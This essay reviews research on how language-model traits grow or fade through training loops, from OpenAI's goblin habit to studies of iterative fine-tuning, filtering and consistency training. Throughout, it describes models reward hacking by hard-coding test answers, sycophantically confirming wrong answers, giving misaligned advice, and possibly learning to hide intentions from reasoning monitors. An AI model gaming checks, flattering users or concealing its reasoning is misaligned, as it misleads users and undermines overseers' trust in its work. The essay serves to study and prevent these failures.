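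A network that learns habits across many questions can fail like this even if the verifier never rejects a correct answer. A habit that always passes has a weight of 1, while actually doing the arithmetic, which succeeds 85% of the time, has a weight of 0.85. This would also explain why the models did not exploit the "python" trigger when Egashira and colleagues made it work only half the time.

The verifier's acceptance rate is misleading for the two loops with rejections. After ten rounds, the verifier accepts 97% of the answers from the failing loop and only 90% of those from the successful one.

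## OpenAI's goblins and experiments on traits passed between model generations

In late 2025, OpenAI's chatbots began increasingly to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for playful language. The reward applied under only one optional setting, but the habit also grew outside that setting and appeared in the next model. Soon afterward, researchers at the University of Chicago retrained small models on their own outputs and found that most traits didn't grow. The difference depends on whether anything in the loop gives the trait a higher selection weight.

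### How OpenAI found the cause

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked that a check of its verbal habits include creature words. In ChatGPT, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time; a word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

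The use of creature words rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated in responses from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. For Nerdy, OpenAI instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

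People who choose a nerdy personality may simply ask about fantasy games more often. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

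1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the outputs it generates during training.
4. Developers use some of these outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model then produces the word even more readily.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were part of the same habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

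OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. The instruction discourages the words only in Codex and doesn't change the model's weights.

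### What the evidence says about the reward

The audit is good evidence that creature words covaried positively with the reward, which amplification requires. Because the audit compared outputs for the same task, differences in what Nerdy users ask about can't explain the result.

It doesn't show that the words themselves caused the higher scores. Perhaps playful outputs scored higher and also contained more goblins. The words would spread either way, but the right remedy depends on the cause. If playfulness raised the scores, any reward for playful writing could amplify other verbal habits that come with it. OpenAI also doesn't report how large the score differences were or how common the words were at first, so we can't calculate how fast the habit should have grown.

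The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, written before OpenAI's explanation, provides some outside evidence for the rise. It cites a chart from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, that showed creature words increasing across GPT models. Arena did not instruct the models to avoid these words.

Most of the post's tests produced no goblins. Asked ten times for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and it mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The post took this as slight evidence against an effect of training on human feedback. But ten answers are too few to rule out a rare habit. If 1% of answers mentioned a goblin, a sample of ten would contain none about 90% of the time.

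### Two routes out of the Nerdy personality

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without that prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, mentions might have tripled from 2% to 6% of Nerdy answers and from 0.02% to 0.06% of the others. A change in weights that both settings share could have this effect by multiplying the odds of the word by a similar factor in each.

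Reusing outputs in fine-tuning is a second way the habit could have spread, because it can teach the habit without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the reused outputs, so its report doesn't show how much each way contributed.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such habits spread in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers fine-tuned the models on answers that always mentioned a goblin. Each training run used a single *system prompt*, an instruction placed before the conversation, and the researchers then tested the model under other system prompts. The table shows how often the test answers mentioned goblins, averaged over three training prompts.

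| Fine-tuning on goblin answers | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under a specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under the specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

One prompt they studied was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After training under it alone, the model mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often under that prompt than elsewhere, so the habit hardly spread. But once a model had learned the habit without a system prompt, more training under a specific prompt also raised goblin mentions elsewhere, from 46.4% to 68.0%.

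The two routes may therefore reinforce each other, since creature words in general fine-tuning data could make the effect of a later Nerdy reward spread further. If so, the habit can't be divided into fixed shares for each route.

Zhao and colleagues also showed that reinforcement learning can spread a behavior to other prompts without reuse of outputs. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that let the model define its own test and pass it. Training used only one system prompt, which described an expert Python programmer. Afterward the model exploited the loophole in 49.8% of answers under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to.

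This makes direct transfer in OpenAI's models more plausible, but the two behaviors differ because every coding problem named the test function, which reminded the model of the loophole regardless of the system prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tested goblins only in supervised fine-tuning, which can have different side effects from reinforcement learning. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used both methods to strengthen each of 24 traits and measured the effect on the others. These side effects had a correlation of only 0.42 between the two methods, compared with 0.71 between different models fine-tuned toward the same traits.

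No published experiment on the goblins separates the effect of transfer during reinforcement learning from the effect of reusing outputs in fine-tuning. Developers could test this by training one copy of a model with the Nerdy reward but no reused outputs, and another on the reused outputs without the reward.

A penalty can keep a habit from spreading by either method. Zhao and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." while penalizing it for moving away from its original behavior when it had no system prompt. The penalty reduced mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. In the coding experiment, a similar penalty reduced use of the loophole to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy.

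### Seven traits copied from model to model

OpenAI's loop combined a reward with reused outputs. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied what happens when developers reuse outputs without a reward, and then added a preference. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.)

They gave models one of seven traits: a mystical tone they call bliss, misalignment in the form of risky financial advice, hopelessness, superstitious optimism about luck, sycophancy, pessimism about NVIDIA's stock, or a cynical view of humanity. They used a small set of examples to teach the trait to a first model, the *seed model*, then trained each new model on the previous model's outputs.

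| Training | What each new model learns from | Where each cycle starts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The previous model's answers to requests for advice | The initial model, in most runs |
| Synthetic documents | Free-form documents by the previous model | The initial model, in most runs |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs that rank the previous model's answer above the initial model's | The previous model, or the initial one in a variant |

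GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model's answers to 12 prompts expressed the trait, from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if any model from the fourth cycle on scored at least 15 points above the seed model.

Traits mostly held steady or faded with fine-tuning and synthetic documents. Only 12 of 270 document runs met the definition of amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In the chat experiments, bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

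Every output here has the same selection weight, so the covariance rule predicts no systematic growth, and a trait's share can change only through genetic drift or an imperfect refit. Suppose half of a model's outputs have some trait, and each new model exactly copies the trait's share in its training sample. After four cycles, the share will typically have moved up or down by 18 percentage points with 30 outputs per cycle, compared with 3 points with 1,000. Runs with few outputs per cycle can therefore pass the 15-point threshold by chance, especially since one high score in any later cycle is enough.

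The results partly fit this explanation. In documents written by Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew in some runs with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50. Drift alone would not predict such a sharp change, since its typical size would fall only from 18 to 14 points. In chat, the luck trait grew in some runs with 24 seed examples, but with 26 its scores were near zero by the sixth cycle.

Roe and colleagues repeated the chat settings that had produced growth, using new random seeds. When they kept the same seed model, 43 of 170 repeats grew. When they retrained the seed model too, only 1 of 170 did. Hopelessness grew in 20 of 30 repeats from the same seed models, a much higher rate than the other traits, and chance in later cycles can't easily explain that. Some seed models apparently had a flaw, such as a tendency to repeat themselves, that each refit made worse.

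### Why a standing preference makes traits grow

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In the main version, Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as preferred over the initial model's, to imitate users who consistently prefer newer models. This favors whatever the latest model does more often than the initial one, even though the preference isn't based on any particular trait.

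When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, the bliss and luck traits grew over a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment very little. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the luck and misanthropy traits did not grow meaningfully in most runs.

To illustrate the difference, suppose that a trait appears in 10% of the initial model's answers and 20% of the seed model's, and that each cycle raises the trait's log odds by half the gap between the latest model and the initial one.

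| Cycle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing from the latest model | 20% | 27% | 41% | 63% | 87% | 98% |
| Restarting from the initial model | 20% | 14% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

A continuing model adds each gain to the earlier ones, which widens the gap and makes the next gain larger. A restarted model has to cover the whole gap again in one cycle, and here it gets only halfway. Stronger training could make a restarted loop grow too. Roe and colleagues saw some growth after restarts when they combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, but it stopped after the second cycle.

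Training Qwen3-4B continually on its own documents, without a preference, produced no significant growth, so continuing from the latest weights was not enough by itself.

Roe and colleagues suggest restarting from the initial model as a defense. This works less well for fine-tuning on selected answers than for training on preference pairs. Maximum-likelihood fine-tuning pulls the model toward the selected answers wherever it starts, while a preference pair only gives a direction in which to change the model, so the result depends more on the starting point.

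A company could therefore restart every generation and still amplify a habit. Suppose a reward triples the frequency of a rare word in each generation, and the next model inherits half of that frequency through its fine-tuning data. The word then becomes 1.5 times as common with each generation. If the next model inherited only a quarter, the word would become rarer despite the reward. In its report, OpenAI doesn't give the figures needed for this calculation or say whether GPT-5.5 continued from GPT-5.4's weights.

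### Growth with and without a loss of coherence

In fine-tuning and document training, when a trait grew stronger, the quality of the text usually fell. One model reached nearly the maximum score for luck with answers that were mostly repeated emojis. Models trained toward hopelessness repeated apologies or echoed the prompt. In these cases, the judge was partly scoring broken text as a stronger trait.

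Roe and colleagues see the loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, but their results include exceptions. Some increasingly sycophantic models stayed fluent on the surface while praising plans such as stopping medication. With continual DPO, coherence scores often remained high, although sentences became much shorter.

A trait could also grow under DPO without diversity collapsing. In the luck experiment, the effective number of plausible next words first rose along with the trait, and it fell sharply only in the runs where coherence collapsed.

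The goblins are another exception, because an answer with one unnecessary goblin can still be coherent and helpful. OpenAI says that no failing evaluation or spike in a training metric pointed to the problem.

The Chicago experiments would also have missed a habit that rare. If a word rose from 0.1% to 0.275% of answers, an increase of 175%, a score measuring its frequency out of 100 would rise by less than 0.2 points, far below the 15-point threshold for amplification.

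Slow growth would be just as hard to see. If a trait starts in 5% of outputs, and each cycle gives those outputs 1.05 times the weight of the rest, six cycles raise its share only to 6.6%. Most of the Chicago runs were short, and they used models with at most 70 billion parameters, single-turn prompts and small training sets. A large developer trains on far more outputs, which reduces drift but does not stop a small, consistent advantage from compounding.

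## Filters that remove bad outputs and leave the tendency

When OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data, it removed the outputs that showed the habit. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested the best case for such a filter, in which it catches every bad output. They gave a model coding problems with a prompt that encouraged cheating, then trained it only on the honest answers it wrote. The model still became more likely to cheat.

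### Honest answers to a dishonest prompt

For each problem, GPT-4o-mini had to write a short program and was given several test cases, one of which was wrong. The wrong test might require a program that finds the largest of three numbers to return 10 when one of them is 30. A correct program fails that test, so to pass every test the model has to *special-case* its program, which means writing in the wrong answer for that one input. This is a form of *reward hacking*, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the score.

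The experiment had three steps:

1. The model answered under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case. It did so in 28% of its answers.
2. The researchers drew ten answers per problem and kept one that didn't special-case, using a language model as the judge. They then checked the set by hand and removed two or three cases the judge had missed, which left 146 answers.
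3. They fine-tuned the model on these answers with the system prompt removed.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model special-cased significantly more often than the original. As a control, the researchers trained another copy on honest answers but left the system prompt in place. That copy special-cased less often than it had before training.

Training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much special-casing as training only on special-cased answers with the prompt. One reader objected that the comparison is uneven, because a model that always sees the prompt in training can learn to cheat only when instructed to. The objection seems right to me. In the goblin experiments, too, a habit learned under one prompt hardly appeared under others.

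### What the filter didn't check

The filter checked only the finished program, but each answer also contained the reasoning that led to it. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one, it planned to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy a faulty test, then wrote a program that correctly returned the largest. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training on such reasoning made the model think about passing tests without being told to, and that this led to more cheating.

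The reweighting rule covers this case if it allows for the two prompts. Let q(x) be the probability of answer x with the encouraging prompt and p(x) its probability without it, and let a(x) be 1 if the filter accepts x and 0 if it doesn't. The training answers follow q(x)·a(x), but the model being refitted starts from p(x), so the selection weight is

w(x) ∝ a(x)·q(x)/p(x)

The filter controls only a(x). Anything else that the prompt made more common can spread, because refitting copies whatever the accepted answers share.

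Suppose the model reasons about passing the tests in 56% of its answers with the prompt and 10% without it. Half of the answers with this reasoning special-case the tests, and no others do. With the prompt, 28% of answers then special-case the tests, as in the experiment. The filter removes these, leaving 72 of every 100 answers, and 28 of those 72 still contain test-focused reasoning. Training on the remaining answers raises the share with such reasoning from 10% to 39% when the prompt is absent.

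An exact refit would still end the cheating, since no training answer contains any. But 146 examples may not be enough to break the model's tendency to act on its reasoning. If half of the test-focused answers still led to special-casing, the special-casing rate would rise from 5% to 19%. To prevent an increase, training would have to cut the share of test-focused answers that lead to special-casing from half to below 13%.

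The same calculation can explain why the result differed between models. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the prompt, special-casing rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often. A model that reasons about the tests in 80% of its answers would do so less after training on a set of answers where 39% do. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more special-casing than leaving it in.

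### Objections and a missing experiment

Readers of the forum post suggested other explanations. One was that discarding the cheating answers might also discard the problems on which the model cheats easily. On the remaining problems, the closest the model gets to cheating could be talking about it. The researchers replied that they sampled ten answers per problem, so they could often find an honest one even where the model usually cheated.

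Another reader suspected that the judge had missed some cheating. The researchers replied that they had checked the 146 answers by hand. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

Others did not find the result surprising, because developers already use prompt self-distillation, in which they generate answers with a helpful prompt and train the model on them without it, so that the model behaves as if the prompt were still there. The researchers agreed that their method was a variant of this, but they were surprised that the prompt's influence outweighed a training set in which every final answer was honest.

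Several readers asked for a version trained only on the programs, without the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this would be informative but had not run it, so it is plausible but not established that the reasoning text explains the effect. Filtering the reasoning as well would be another test. One of the researchers predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

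Filtering the reasoning to fix the problem has its own risk, because a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. The researchers think that removing a prompt in this way is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat on tests.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

The two predictions differ because GPT-4o-mini may have picked up the tendency in a second way. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. In the setup that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, a prompt tells a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those sequences sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal.

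A filter that looks for the trait in the data would find nothing to remove. But the effect has limits. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers found it in Gemma-3-4B. The 2026 paper ties the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

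Azarbal and colleagues expected subliminal effects to disappear when the student and the teacher are different base models. Since GPT-4o-mini's answers also affected other models, subliminal learning can't fully explain the cheating. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

### Reversing the prompts

If removing an encouraging prompt spreads cheating, the opposite change should reduce it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a method based on this idea, called *recontextualization*, which generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior and trains on them under prompts that permit it. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is then below 1 for misbehavior, which counteracts a score that rewards it.

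Suppose 20% of answers cheat under the permissive prompt and 5% under the discouraging one, and a flawed score gives cheating answers three times the weight of honest ones. Generating and training under the permissive prompt would raise cheating to 43%. Generating under the discouraging prompt and training under the permissive one would give a training set with 14% cheating, so training would lower the rate under the permissive prompt even though the score still favors cheating.

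The researchers who developed the method tested it by fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on its best-of-50 answers, selected by an easily gamed score. When they used the same prompt for generation and training, gaming increased, even if the prompt discouraged it. Gaming decreased when the training prompt was more permissive of it than the generation prompt. A general request to overfit the evaluation criteria worked better than one that named the specific trick, so developers may not need to foresee each flaw.

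They also ran three rounds of expert iteration on Qwen3-8B with a score that rewarded both quality and sycophancy. On prompts that invited sycophancy, recontextualization matched the quality of ordinary training and produced less sycophancy.

When the reward included a lie detector that caught 95% of lies, recontextualization reduced deception from 11.2% to 6.0%, while ordinary training reduced it to 4.4%. In some experiments, recontextualization also made models slightly worse at following instructions. In a test with a weaker detector, the researchers later traced much of its benefit to a side effect of their reinforcement learning algorithm, because random prompts worked about as well.

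The 2026 results mostly concern a closely related method, *inoculation prompting*, which adds a request for the bad behavior to the training prompts and removes it afterward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time while the request was present and almost never after it was removed. Inoculation worked less well in Zhao and colleagues' coding experiment, where the model still exploited the loophole in 23% to 45% of answers, depending on the system prompt, compared with about half without any protection. Those results also varied widely, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why inoculation worked better in one than the other.

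Even when inoculation works, the tendency can remain in the model, tied to the prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a finding that statements resembling the training request can bring the misbehavior back, even if they mean the opposite. It also notes that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### Seven methods and four planted faults

In the experiments so far, the researchers changed the prompt between generation and training. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied what happens when a model that already has a fault trains on its own outputs. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they made 108 faulty models from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults:

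- **Reward hacking**, such as writing the expected test results into a program.
- **Emergent misalignment**, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, here risky financial advice, leads to bad behavior in general.
- **A spurious correlation**, in which the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- **Sycophancy**, in which the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a math problem.

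The models were deliberately made sycophantic with about 20 training examples, all of them correct. In each, a user gave the right greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. After training, the models confirmed wrong answers 78% of the time on average. A filter for false statements would have passed all of these examples, because each showed the model agreeing with a user who was right.

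The researchers then applied seven methods of *consistency training*, which pushes a model to agree with itself. Five create new training answers from the model's own outputs. The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. The first and last rows are comparisons that Africa and Mani ran on four of the models.

| Training answers | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
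|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per prompt, no selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| The answer the model is most confident in, out of three | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
| The best of three differently generated answers, chosen by a ranking model | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Answers that stay the same in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 |
| The model's revision of its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 |
| One answer with the model's own score attached | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 |
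| The answer an outside reward model scores highest | −6.2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The other two methods train the model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue. They reduced reward hacking more, by about 50 points, but also raised sycophancy more, by 10 and 19 points.

Across all seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. The spurious correlation fell in half the runs, as it would by chance. Results varied a lot within each method. Three methods lowered reward hacking on average but did so in fewer than half of their runs.

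### Testing whether selection was responsible

For methods that pick the highest-scoring answer, Africa and Mani derived a test that amounts to the covariance rule for best-of-n. If a fault is equally common among low-scoring and high-scoring answers, any change in the fault must come from something other than selection.

In most cases, the fault's frequency differed by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. In one, it ranged from 47% to 56%. Picking the best of three moves the average answer from the 50th to the 75th percentile, so a steady difference of that size would change the fault's frequency by only 2 or 3 points, far too little to explain a 28-point drop.

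They also varied the number of candidates for three methods when testing reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B. With one answer per prompt, which leaves nothing to select, reward hacking fell by 15% to 22%. Drawing up to 16 candidates gave little or no further improvement, and the ranking-model method made reward hacking worse with two or four candidates. Most of the reduction must therefore come from training on the model's own outputs rather than from choosing among them.

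An ideal refit to unselected outputs would change nothing, so the cause must be either an imperfect refit or a difference between the training answers and the model's usual output. Africa and Mani favor the second explanation but say a full account is still missing. When they replaced half the training answers with ones from a 70-billion-parameter model, the reduction in reward hacking shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%, even though the larger model is more capable. Answers from an 8-billion-parameter model without the planted fault doubled the reduction. I suspect the planted habit was also fragile, since a short fine-tuning had created it and another could weaken it.

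Sycophancy, by contrast, barely changed without selection but rose under four of the five methods that create new answers, so Africa and Mani conclude that selecting or scoring answers contributes to it. The evidence for this is weaker because only one method differed significantly from training without selection in a direct comparison (p = 0.042). Also, the unselected answers were always the model's most likely ones, while most of the methods sampled at random.

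Two of the four methods don't choose among candidates. One of them, the revision method, asks the model to improve a draft, then trains it on the resulting answer with that request removed. The coding experiment had the same mismatch between the prompts used for generation and training. This mismatch could make a model more agreeable even without selection, though nobody has tested this.

### Rejection sampling with an outside reward model

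The last row of the table is the closest to how developers usually practice rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because the reward model was trained separately. Africa and Mani ran this version 20 times per fault:

| Fault | Runs in which it fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | 0.263 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | 0.041 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | 0.503 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | 0.0004 |

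Only the sycophancy result is statistically strong, and sycophancy rose by just 1.5 points on average. The test also counts runs with no change as runs where the fault didn't fall, so a model that already agreed with every wrong answer would count toward the increase. The result for emergent misalignment would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing four faults. Reward hacking fell by about as much as it did without selection, so the reward model doesn't seem to have helped.

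None of these scores was designed to measure responses to dangerous requests. After consistency training, scores on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with such requests, rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. Part of that rise may come from models regaining the ability to answer coherently, since incoherent answers also score near zero.

The results depended heavily on the starting model. The five answer-creating methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but left it almost unchanged in the version already trained to follow instructions. At 70 billion parameters, emergent misalignment fell in all ten runs, but reward hacking rose by 23 points on average and did not fall in any run.

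Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat in a more consistent way, and that this makes the behavior harder to disrupt. They found that the answers of small and large models differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, which tends to follow a fixed pattern of validation and praise. The large models had only one random seed each, so the reversal is preliminary, but it is a reason not to assume that a fault will fade in a large model because it fades in a small one.
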